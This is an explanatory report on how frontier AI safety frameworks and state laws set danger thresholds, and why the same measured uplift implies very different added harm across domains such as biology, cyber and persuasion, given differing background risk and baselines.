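# Fixed danger thresholds for frontier AI when background risk differs by domain

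## What are danger thresholds, and what is background risk?

A danger threshold is a line that a company or government sets in advance to define when an AI model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. These thresholds apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence. Most describe either something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or how much it helps a person who tries. Background risk is the harm, such as thefts, attacks and deceptions, that a society would suffer over some period if the model did not exist. It varies enormously between fields, and many thresholds do not refer to it.

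As in product safety, "risk" means the probability of harm together with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international safety standard and adds that experts have not yet reached a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models.

### Where the thresholds came from

Thresholds usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks typically also cover tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities, security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), restrictions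 on use after release, and the conditions under which the company will stop developing or deploying a model.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that Anthropic developed the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, with METR and published it in September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers committed to stating the point at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with thresholds based on capabilities.

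Lawmakers then built on the practice. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to sort risk into measurable tiers defined by what models can do.

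None of this specifies how much danger is too much. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standard; developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under the European code, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable, but they must choose it beforehand so that they cannot loosen it when a release is near. The law therefore gives force to thresholds that each company has set for itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, examined the leading developers' thresholds and found them ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for an outsider to compare.

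### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold must be defined by something people can check. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three candidates, which differ in how easy they are to measure and how close they are to the harm people care about.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher. Developers can count operations, and even forecast them before training starts, but no one can count or forecast danger in the same way. However, the count has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its Act, the first stage of training, on large bodies of text, used 90 to 99 percent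 of the total compute, and using more compute in that stage reliably produced a more capable model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training and from training one model on the output of another, and regulators' counts often omit that computation.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A Chinese news article, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), also reports that he recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. Even the lower threshold can only identify models that deserve a closer look, which is the only use Koessler and colleagues would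 make of compute.

A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers safeguards once a model has it. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes how someone's use of an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, and picks an ability that this path requires. It then tests each new model for that ability and can release the model if the ability is absent. Otherwise, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place before release, and must withhold the model if it cannot. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen.

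A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already use such limits. In principle, a risk threshold is the best of the three because it is defined only in terms of harm. A company could also use it to hold biological and digital dangers to the same standard, measured in deaths or dollars.

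Companies nevertheless based their thresholds on capabilities, with good reason, because the risk from a frontier model is extremely hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are so rare that no one has good statistics on them. The knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and with what means. Koessler and colleagues add that a company whose release depends on a low estimate has a strong incentive to produce one. Testing whether a model can carry out a specified task is much easier than estimating its risk. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes capability thresholds as a compromise, more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

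The drawback of this compromise is that an ability is only a proxy for risk. The harm it leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. Testing the model alone does not measure these factors. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies writing thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave much less attention to how likely that was. They warned that a threshold may be stricter than it needs to be, because other obstacles would have prevented the harm. Thresholds for different abilities may also unintentionally correspond to different levels of risk, so that safety work is misdirected.

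They recommend combining the two approaches. A company would first decide how much risk it will accept, then model the paths to harm to work out which abilities would push risk past that level, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. Day-to-day decisions would still rest mainly on capability tests. Background risk matters in the modelling step, because nobody can work out how much harm an ability would add without some idea of who is already trying to cause harm and how often they succeed.

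### Uplift, baseline and background risk

Several terms for describing that addition sound alike, and writers on AI do not always use them in the same way. To keep them apart, suppose that a shop in a small town starts to sell an electric lock pick.

| Term | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | The improvement in a person's performance at a task when they have the model, compared with the baseline | People with the electric pick open more practice locks in an hour than people with hand tools |
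| Baseline | The state of the world with which one compares the model | A town where burglars have hand tools only |
| Background risk | The harm expected in a domain or population over a period if the model did not exist | The burglaries the town would have this year if the shop had never stocked the pick |
| Marginal risk | The difference in risk between a world with the model and the chosen baseline | The burglaries to expect this year beyond those that hand tools alone would bring |
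| Absolute risk | The whole of the risk, whatever its cause | All the burglaries to expect this year with the pick on sale |

Baseline and background risk are the easiest pair of terms to confuse. Koessler and colleagues write "baseline risk" for what is here called background risk. Background risk is an amount of harm, whereas a baseline is a choice about what to compare with what. Suppose a rival shop has been selling an equally good pick for a year. The new pick gives a burglar a good deal of uplift compared with hand tools, but none compared with the rival's pick. Changing the baseline changes the measured uplift but not the number of burglaries in the town.

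Even with the same baseline, the pick's effect on break-ins can depend on the town. Where burglars work every night, it may lead to many more break-ins. In a village where nobody has broken into a house for thirty years, it may lead to none, although a villager who tried it on a practice lock would do as well as anyone else. An experiment with practice locks measures uplift, but it cannot show which of the two places the pick is going to.

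Uplift and risk can both be expressed as a ratio or as an amount. Relative uplift is a ratio, such as people with the tool succeeding twice as often. An absolute increase is the added probability or harm, such as two more successes in every hundred attempts or ten more burglaries a year. Koessler and colleagues argue that any limit on marginal risk should use absolute terms. Their reason is that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because so many more people die of heart attacks.

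Marginal risk is the natural measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as computer crime. If AI would create an entirely new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier level of harm to subtract, so the marginal and absolute risks are equal. Most of the dangers in company frameworks already exist in some form.

### One threshold, several backgrounds

A threshold is fixed if the same ability or degree of uplift triggers safeguards regardless of how much harm the domain already contains. Can such a threshold mean the same danger in biology, computer security, and persuasion, and among different groups of users? The findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which suggests that legislators wanted something that responds to the size of the danger.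 The scale of the risk from an ability cannot be judged without specifying who will use it and where. Fixed thresholds do have a practical advantage, because a company can write them down before it knows how its next model will perform, and outsiders can hold the company to them. Adjusting thresholds for background risk would require another estimate that interested parties could dispute.

Background risk differs between domains in kind as well as in size. In biology, catastrophic attacks are almost unknown, so any estimate of the background rests on a few cases and a lot of expert judgement, but a single successful attack could kill a vast number of people. In computer security, crime is constant and costly, and analysts can at least roughly estimate the background. In persuasion, people constantly try to change one another's minds, mostly by legitimate means, and it is hard to say which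 of these attempts count as harm. Background risk also differs between users. Some are much closer than others to hurting themselves or someone else before they talk to a model, so the same answer can be far more or less dangerous depending on who receives it.

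## Why can the same uplift mean very different amounts of harm?

The amount of harm a measured uplift causes also depends on how often people attempt the task in order to hurt someone and how much damage they do when they succeed.

### Expected harm and added harm

Risk analysts usually break the expected harm from one kind of attack into factors. Over a year,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide N further into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI could change these separately, since an easier crime may tempt new people into it while a faster tool lets each of them try more often.

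A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the formula to criminal groups that break into small firms' systems, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. It assumes that, without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives losses of roughly $102 million a year. The inputs are rough. For example, security firms' figures for the average ransom across companies of all sizes ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million.

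The harm that AI adds is the difference between two such products:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without it. Anterola and colleagues calculate this difference for each kind of attack and then sum the results. The second product is the background risk. If AI multiplies the total by some ratio r, the equation becomes

added harm = background risk × (r − 1)

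So r can be the same in two domains while the added harm differs by as much as their backgrounds do.

### Ratios and amounts

In an invented example, domain A has 1,000 expected deaths a year and domain B has 10. A model that doubles the harm in both adds 1,000 deaths a year in A and 10 in B. If a regulator allowed a model to add at most 100 deaths a year in either domain, the model would reach that limit when deaths rose to 1.1 times the background in A, or 11 times the background in B.

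| Invented figures | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Background deaths a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Deaths added by a doubling | 1,000 | 10 |
| Multiple of background at which added deaths reach 100 | 1.1 | 11 |

For a regulator with that limit, a threshold at twice the background risk would trigger too late in A, where the model would already be adding ten times the permitted number of deaths. In B, it would trigger when the model was adding only a tenth of the permitted number.

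Koessler and colleagues rely on the same arithmetic when they compare heart attacks with shark attacks to argue for setting limits in absolute terms. However, absolute limits depend on how broadly a domain is defined. If the regulator split domain A into ten parts and allowed 100 deaths in each, a model could add 1,000 in total. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits for narrower categories of risk. Ratios also depend on this definition, because ransom attacks on hospitals could double while cybercrime as a whole hardly changed.

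In an example from a single field, Anterola and colleagues divided an estimate of the world's annual cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack and assigned two very different kinds the same success rate of 10 percent. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion in all. For attacks that compromise systems on a national scale, they assumed 12 attempts a year and $10 billion per success, or $12 billion in all. Doubling the success rate would add $80 billion of harm from phishing and $12 billion from national-scale attacks, although a test that measured only success rates would give the same result for both. The figures for the ten kinds of attack are fitted to the overall total, so they illustrate how the same uplift can cause different amounts of harm but are poor evidence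 of how much harm either kind does.

### Attacks with several stages

A serious attack usually requires several things to go right in turn. The attacker might have to get into a network, gain control of more machines, and then copy the data out without anyone noticing. If every stage is necessary, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for the stages:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

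Each p is the chance of completing that stage for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. Doubling any p doubles P, but the absolute increase in P depends on the other stages.

Imagine an attack with four stages whose chances of success are 50, 40, 50 and 80 percent. The whole attack succeeds 8 percent of the time, and a model that makes the first stage certain raises this to 16 percent. If the last stage instead worked only once in a thousand tries, the same help would raise the attack's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 percent. The same uplift doubles the chance of success in both cases, but over 10,000 attempts it would add 800 successes to the first attack and one to the second.

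The ransom attacks on small firms are closer to the first pattern. Anterola and colleagues reproduce a version of that chain in which every stage has at least a 50 percent chance of success, and the total is low only because there are many stages. Biological attacks currently look more like the second pattern. Anterola and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with planning, where the main obstacle is a lack of information, and continues with stages that require materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. If those physical stages remain close to impossible, the overall chance of success can stay very low even when a language model helps greatly with planning.

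One hard stage is less reassuring if there are several ways past it. When an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose the last stage of the second attack, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, can also be completed by another route that works 5 percent of the time. The stage then succeeds about 5.1 percent of the time and the whole attack about 0.5 percent of the time, roughly fifty times as often as before. The model's help at the first stage now adds about half a percentage point to the attack's chance of success, up from a hundredth of a point. Anterola and colleagues consider this a real concern in biology, because there is more than one way to obtain a dangerous agent and more than one way to spread it. An analyst who assigns a single small probability to either stage will underestimate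 the danger.

Routes add up in this way only if the attacker can try them all. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues separately treat cases where choosing one route rules out the others. A thief stealing a company's data might send it through a disguised network connection or pay an employee to carry it out on a USB stick, but a failed attempt at either could expose the whole operation. If two routes each work 30 percent of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 51 percent chance of success, compared with 30 percent for one who must choose.

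The calculation also changes if a model helps with several stages at once. If each of four stages has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. Doubling the chance at one stage raises the overall chance to two in 10,000, while doubling it at all four raises it to 16 in 10,000. A developer who tests each ability separately could find that none matters much alone and miss their combined effect.

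Stages can also depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to always complete two stages and the other half always fail at both. Each stage then has a 50 percent pass rate, and multiplying the rates gives 25 percent, although half of the attackers succeed. The formula avoids this error only if the analyst measures the second stage's pass rate among attackers who passed the first. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

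### Ceilings

A probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so the more often people succeed without help, the smaller the factor by which a model can improve their success rate. People who already succeed 60 percent of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.67. A threshold set at a twofold improvement, the signal Anthropic has used in its biology trials, would not trigger on such a task even if the model made every attempt succeed, adding 40 successes per hundred attempts. An improvement from 1 to 2 percent would trigger the threshold, though it adds only one success per hundred.

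Some stages of the ransom attack already succeed so often that they leave little room for uplift. Murray and colleagues estimate that, once inside a small firm's network, attackers collect its files 90 percent of the time, and they give the same figure for controlling the malicious software from outside. An AI that made both stages certain to succeed would raise the success rate of the whole attack only from 6.4 to 7.9 percent. To save experts' time, the method skips uplift estimates for stages that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

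The success rate of the attack as a whole also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a rate of 6.4 percent can rise at most about sixteenfold. The number of attempts and the harm per success have no comparable limit, and they are also harder to estimate. When nine cybersecurity experts judged how AI would change the ransom scenario, they disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the size of the losses than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues note that the limit may explain some of this difference, because estimates that cannot go above 100 percent have less room to differ.

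### More attempts and worse attacks

A threshold on success rates covers only one way AI can add harm. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and an increase in the total number of attacks "volume uplift". They also consider whether AI lets attackers move on to larger and richer victims, which would raise the harm per success. These effects multiply. If a model raised the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success by 30 percent each, total harm would rise to about 2.2 times the background, but an experiment that measured only success rates would show a 30 percent increase.

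In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative model, most of the harm that AI adds through phishing comes from volume. They supposed that anyone could use an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, through a public interface. They assumed that this would lead to 16 million more phishing attempts a year and raise the success rate from 10 percent to 12 percent. The extra attempts would add about $19 billion of harm. They would still add $16 billion if the success rate stayed at 10 percent, and no test of success rates would detect a change.

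Harm can rise even as the average success rate falls. In the same model, attackers initially make 2,500 attempts a year to breach well-defended organisations through previously unknown software flaws, and 20 percent succeed. AI then draws in less skilled attackers, who make another 125 attempts, of which about one succeeds. The average success rate drops to about 19 percent, but the additional successful attack costs about $50 million.

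Nobody yet knows which of these effects is largest in practice. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor consistently accounted for most of the change, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Most of their estimates came from a language model prompted to play five different security specialists. Human experts assessed only the ransom scenario, and they expected much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

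Treating the factors separately is also a problem because they influence one another. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter objected that the number of attacks might rise sharply once they became very profitable, and that defenders who were losing a lot of money would improve their defences. The reply accepted the point. The methodology paper also acknowledges that its calculations leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although one would expect a higher chance to attract more people.

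The reactions of attackers and defenders could change the amount of harm substantially. Suppose that 100 attempts a year succeed 10 percent of the time, giving 10 successes. If a model doubles the success rate and the better odds attract another 50 attempts, there are 30 successes and three times the harm. If defenders then push the rate back down to 12 percent, there are 18 successes, less than double the original number. An experiment with volunteers would measure the initial doubling but not the extra attempts or the defenders' response.

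### When a ratio is still informative

The case for using absolute amounts depends on someone being able to estimate the background harm. Where nobody can, a ratio may still be useful, for example to compare models in the same domain. If one model raises harm to 1.5 times the background and another raises it to 3 times, the second adds four times as much harm, whatever the background is. A company could use this comparison to decide which of its models most urgently needs safeguards. But the comparison fails if the company has measured only success rates and one model also attracts more attackers.

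Biology is the clearest case of an unknown background. Anterola and colleagues point out that none of the three factors can be observed there. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often the full sequence succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers can still test whether people with a model perform laboratory tasks better than people without one, but converting the resulting ratio into added harm requires assuming a background. If the background is between 10 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, doubling it adds between 10 and 1,000 more. A cautious regulator could act on the upper figure.

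Murray and colleagues observe in their methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, though a loose one. Fifty years without an attack would be surprising if the annual chance were much above 6 percent, but would be compatible with a chance of 3 percent or of one in a million. The lack of attacks also can't be used to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

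When the baseline is zero, uplift can be measured as a difference but not as a ratio, because the ratio would require dividing by zero. If none of 20 people complete a task unaided and 3 of 20 complete it with a model, the improvement is 15 percentage points.

Harm is also hard to estimate when it has no clear upper limit. A pandemic could kill thousands of people or hundreds of millions, and an estimate of h with so wide a range is of little use. But if AI changes the chance of an attack and not its severity, h cancels out of the ratio. Doubling the chance of a pandemic doubles the expected deaths, even if nobody can estimate how many there would be.

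Even the absolute increase in an attack's chance of success is not enough to determine the increase in expected harm, which also depends on the attack's severity. In the earlier example, a model raised the chance of a nearly impossible attack by 0.01 percentage points, which looked negligible. If a successful attack killed ten million people, that increase would mean 1,000 additional expected deaths per attempt.

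*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, completes such a calculation. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. The report estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. This increase of less than one percentage point would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which the report values at about $100 billion. The figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic on average. The $102 million a year from ransom attacks on small firms would have to grow nearly a thousandfold to add as much harm. The report's estimates draw on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events,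 so both probabilities are open to dispute.

Even a careful estimate of this kind can miss the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates total harm when much of it comes from rare, enormous events, because the method captures uncertainty about the average but not the full spread of possible outcomes. They recommend modelling such events separately. If the average depends almost entirely on disasters whose size nobody can estimate, a company may have to fall back on limiting their probability, or the ratio by which a model raises it. But a limit of twice the existing chance makes sense only to someone who believes that the existing chance is tolerable and that double would not be, which is already a judgement about background risk.

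## What do current thresholds say, and what do they compare a model with?

OpenAI, Google and Meta describe in words what a model would have to be able to do, or what kind of harm it would have to make more likely, before it needs extra safeguards. None of them defines a dangerous model by the number of deaths it would add or the factor by which it would raise the existing risk. The descriptions differ between companies and between domains within each company.

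OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its newest models dated 17 November, still used those levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1 and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is at version 2, both from April 2026.

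### Thresholds by company and domain

OpenAI sets two levels in each domain it tracks. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

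Google sets a "critical capability level" for each kind of misuse. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. It rates a model as high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of those scenarios.

The table compares the main levels at which each company requires safeguards before release.

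| Company and domain | What triggers safeguards | Type of wording | Baseline | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Uplift | Tools available in 2021 | Novices with a basic technical background |
| OpenAI, cyber | Removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks | Capability | None in the threshold | None |
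| OpenAI, persuasion | No threshold | – | – | – |
| Google, biology | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and outcome | A world without generative AI | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Google, cyber | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | Uplift and outcome | A world without generative AI | None |
| Google, manipulation | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | Capability and outcome | A world without generative AI | None |
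| Meta, biology | Substantial contribution to the spread or development of biological or chemical weapons | Outcome | None in the threshold | Low- and moderate-skill actors for some weapons, high-skill actors for others |
| Meta, cyber | Substantial contribution to intrusions, software exploits or scams that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Outcome | The cost and time needed without frontier AI | None |
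| Meta, persuasion | No threshold | – | – | – |

All three companies specify whom the model would be helping in their biology thresholds, but none does in its cyber threshold. Without this information, testers don't know whom to recruit and can't measure the relevant uplift, because the same advice could greatly improve a novice's chances and be useless to a professional.

OpenAI's thresholds for the two domains also concern different parts of the expected-harm calculation. The biology threshold is about whether a novice can succeed at all, while the cyber threshold is about the obstacles that limit how many attacks people can carry out. OpenAI explains that automation could scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks". To that extent, the wording already reflects that biological attacks are rare and cyberattacks are common. But OpenAI gives no figure for the current number of attacks or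 for the increase that would be too much.

OpenAI and Meta take some account of existing dangers earlier, when they decide which harms to cover. Both require a harm to be "net new", meaning that people cannot already cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. Ordinary online fraud would fail this test because criminals already commit it, but fraud on a much larger scale or at a much lower cost could pass. The test therefore excludes harms that AI would not change, but it does not measure how much AI would add to the remaining harms.

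Google's wording is the closest to the added-harm formula because it refers to "additional expected harm". Read literally, this means a small proportional uplift could reach the threshold in a domain with high background risk. However, Google does not put a number on "severe scale". It defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and it checks whether a model has reached a level mainly by testing the model's abilities. An outsider can't tell from the document what background risk Google assumed when it chose those capabilities.

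Google also has a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches when it creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". Google has no such level for cyber or manipulation, although it may add more. A model that could contribute to a moderately harmful chemical attack would therefore need safeguards, while one that could contribute to a similarly harmful cyberattack might not. The lower level makes the biology threshold stricter, although Google does not present it as an adjustment for background risk.

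Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, yet it too relies on capability tests. For cyber intrusions and software exploits, it begins with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower. Otherwise it moves on to realistic challenges. A model would be high risk if, for example, it broke into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off any of the network's standard alarms. The result of this test does not depend on how often criminals attempt such break-ins.

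Meta's 2026 revision also changed how much a model has to contribute. Under the February 2025 version, the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, or be an essential factor in it. That condition is hard to meet when other tools could do the same job. Meta now asks whether the model is a material factor, which several models can be at once. The new wording brings more models over the threshold, but Meta also relaxed the consequences. A critical rating used to mean that development should stop, whereas Meta may now continue if it can reduce the risk sufficiently.

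Some thresholds have no baseline because they describe an ability in absolute terms. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Applying this definition does not require an estimate of the world's losses from cybercrime. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra had reached it, making Astra the first of its models to receive the designation.

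Only Google has a threshold for persuasion, which it calls exploratory. OpenAI dropped the domain in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Meta has no persuasion domain, but its cyber domain includes a scenario in which scams that slowly win a victim's trust expand greatly. A model used to scam people out of their savings could therefore cross Meta's cyber threshold, but manipulating their votes would not cross any of Meta's thresholds.

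The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since revised, resembled OpenAI's framework. A model reached Anthropic's biology threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons. Anthropic had no formal threshold for persuasion or cyber, though it listed cyber as a subject for further investigation.

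### The harm line in state law

American state law is more specific about the size of the harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. Both laws apply them whether the deaths come from a pathogen or from a cyberattack on a hospital.

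These figures set a threshold for severity only. The law does not specify how likely the incident must be before the risk is "material", so a developer can't use the figures to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is acceptable.

The California law uses one set of figures but treats the domains differently. In biology, a model need only give expert-level assistance to someone who creates or releases a weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directed the model might therefore fall outside the definition, even if losses exceeded a billion dollars. The list of covered conduct does not include political persuasion.

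Because the $1 billion threshold applies to a "single incident", it can also miss a much larger total in a domain where most of the background consists of small crimes. In the illustrative phishing model by Anterola and colleagues, the extra attempts that AI prompted added about $19 billion of harm a year, but each successful attempt caused only $10,000 of harm. None of that harm would reach the threshold unless a court treated a whole campaign as one incident. A single pandemic would exceed it many times over.

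OpenAI now uses two harm thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the European code and published in May 2026, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

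In money, the legal harm line is more than a hundred times lower, but OpenAI's capability thresholds are nearly the same in both documents, even though a weaker model could presumably cause the smaller harm. The biology thresholds use almost the same words: help for novices relative to the tools of 2021, then help for experts in developing a new threat. The cyber thresholds differ mainly in that the legal document names "small organizations" as the ones who would gain the uplift. The same thresholds could fit both harm lines if any model that enables the smaller disaster also enables the larger one. That is plausible for a contagious pathogen, which may spread far beyond the first victims, but less plausible for cyberattacks, whose costs vary widely. OpenAI does not explain how it derived the thresholds from either harm line.

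SB 53 also has its own baseline. Developers do not have to count the risk from information that a model gives out if people can get substantially the same information from a textbook or another source that is not a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on. This exemption does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

### Baselines before and after AI

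The researchers Alaga and Chen use "pre-AI baseline" for a world without frontier AI models and "post-AI baseline" for the present world, including the AI models people can already use. The Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction between static baselines, which stay the same from one release to the next, and moving baselines, which change as new models and tools appear.

A baseline that excludes AI can still change over time. The tools available in 2021 are a static baseline, but "today without generative AI" changes as laboratory equipment gets cheaper and more information goes online. If an ordinary website published in 2024 gave novices the same help as a new model, the model would still provide uplift over the 2021 tools but none over today's tools without AI.

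The choice of what to compare a model with can determine whether it crosses a threshold. Suppose 9 percent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model. The share who can complete it without the model depends on what else they are allowed to use.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Success without the new model | Absolute increase | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 7 points | 4.5 times |
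| Today's tools without AI | 3% | 6 points | 3 times |
| Today's tools and existing AI models | 8% | 1 point | 1.1 times |
| An equally helpful model that a rival has just released | 9% | None | 1.0 times |

If the threshold were twice the baseline success rate, the new model would need safeguards in the top two rows but not in the bottom two, even though the model and the novices are the same in every row.

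Companies often use more than one of these baselines without pointing this out. OpenAI's governance framework places a model in the lowest biology tier if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and in the next tier if it meaningfully helps novices relative to 2021. The first baseline changes over time and the second is fixed, so as the public internet improves, partly because of AI, a model could meet both descriptions. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what they achieved in 2024. Its cyber threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's next model could cross the threshold by removing a bottleneck that a rival's model had already removed.

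The conflict is more direct at Meta. Its net-new test compares a harm with what people could do without general-purpose AI, but Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment whose control group has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Even a perfectly run study of this kind would not measure what the model adds to a world without AI. In the invented example, the study would find an increase of one percentage point, while the net-new comparison would give six.

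The baseline for Meta's cyber scenarios is also ambiguous. Meta compares an attack's cost and time with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and defines frontier AI as new or substantially modified models that it is itself developing. Read literally, the baseline includes every other company's models, but the net-new test suggests that Meta meant to exclude those too.

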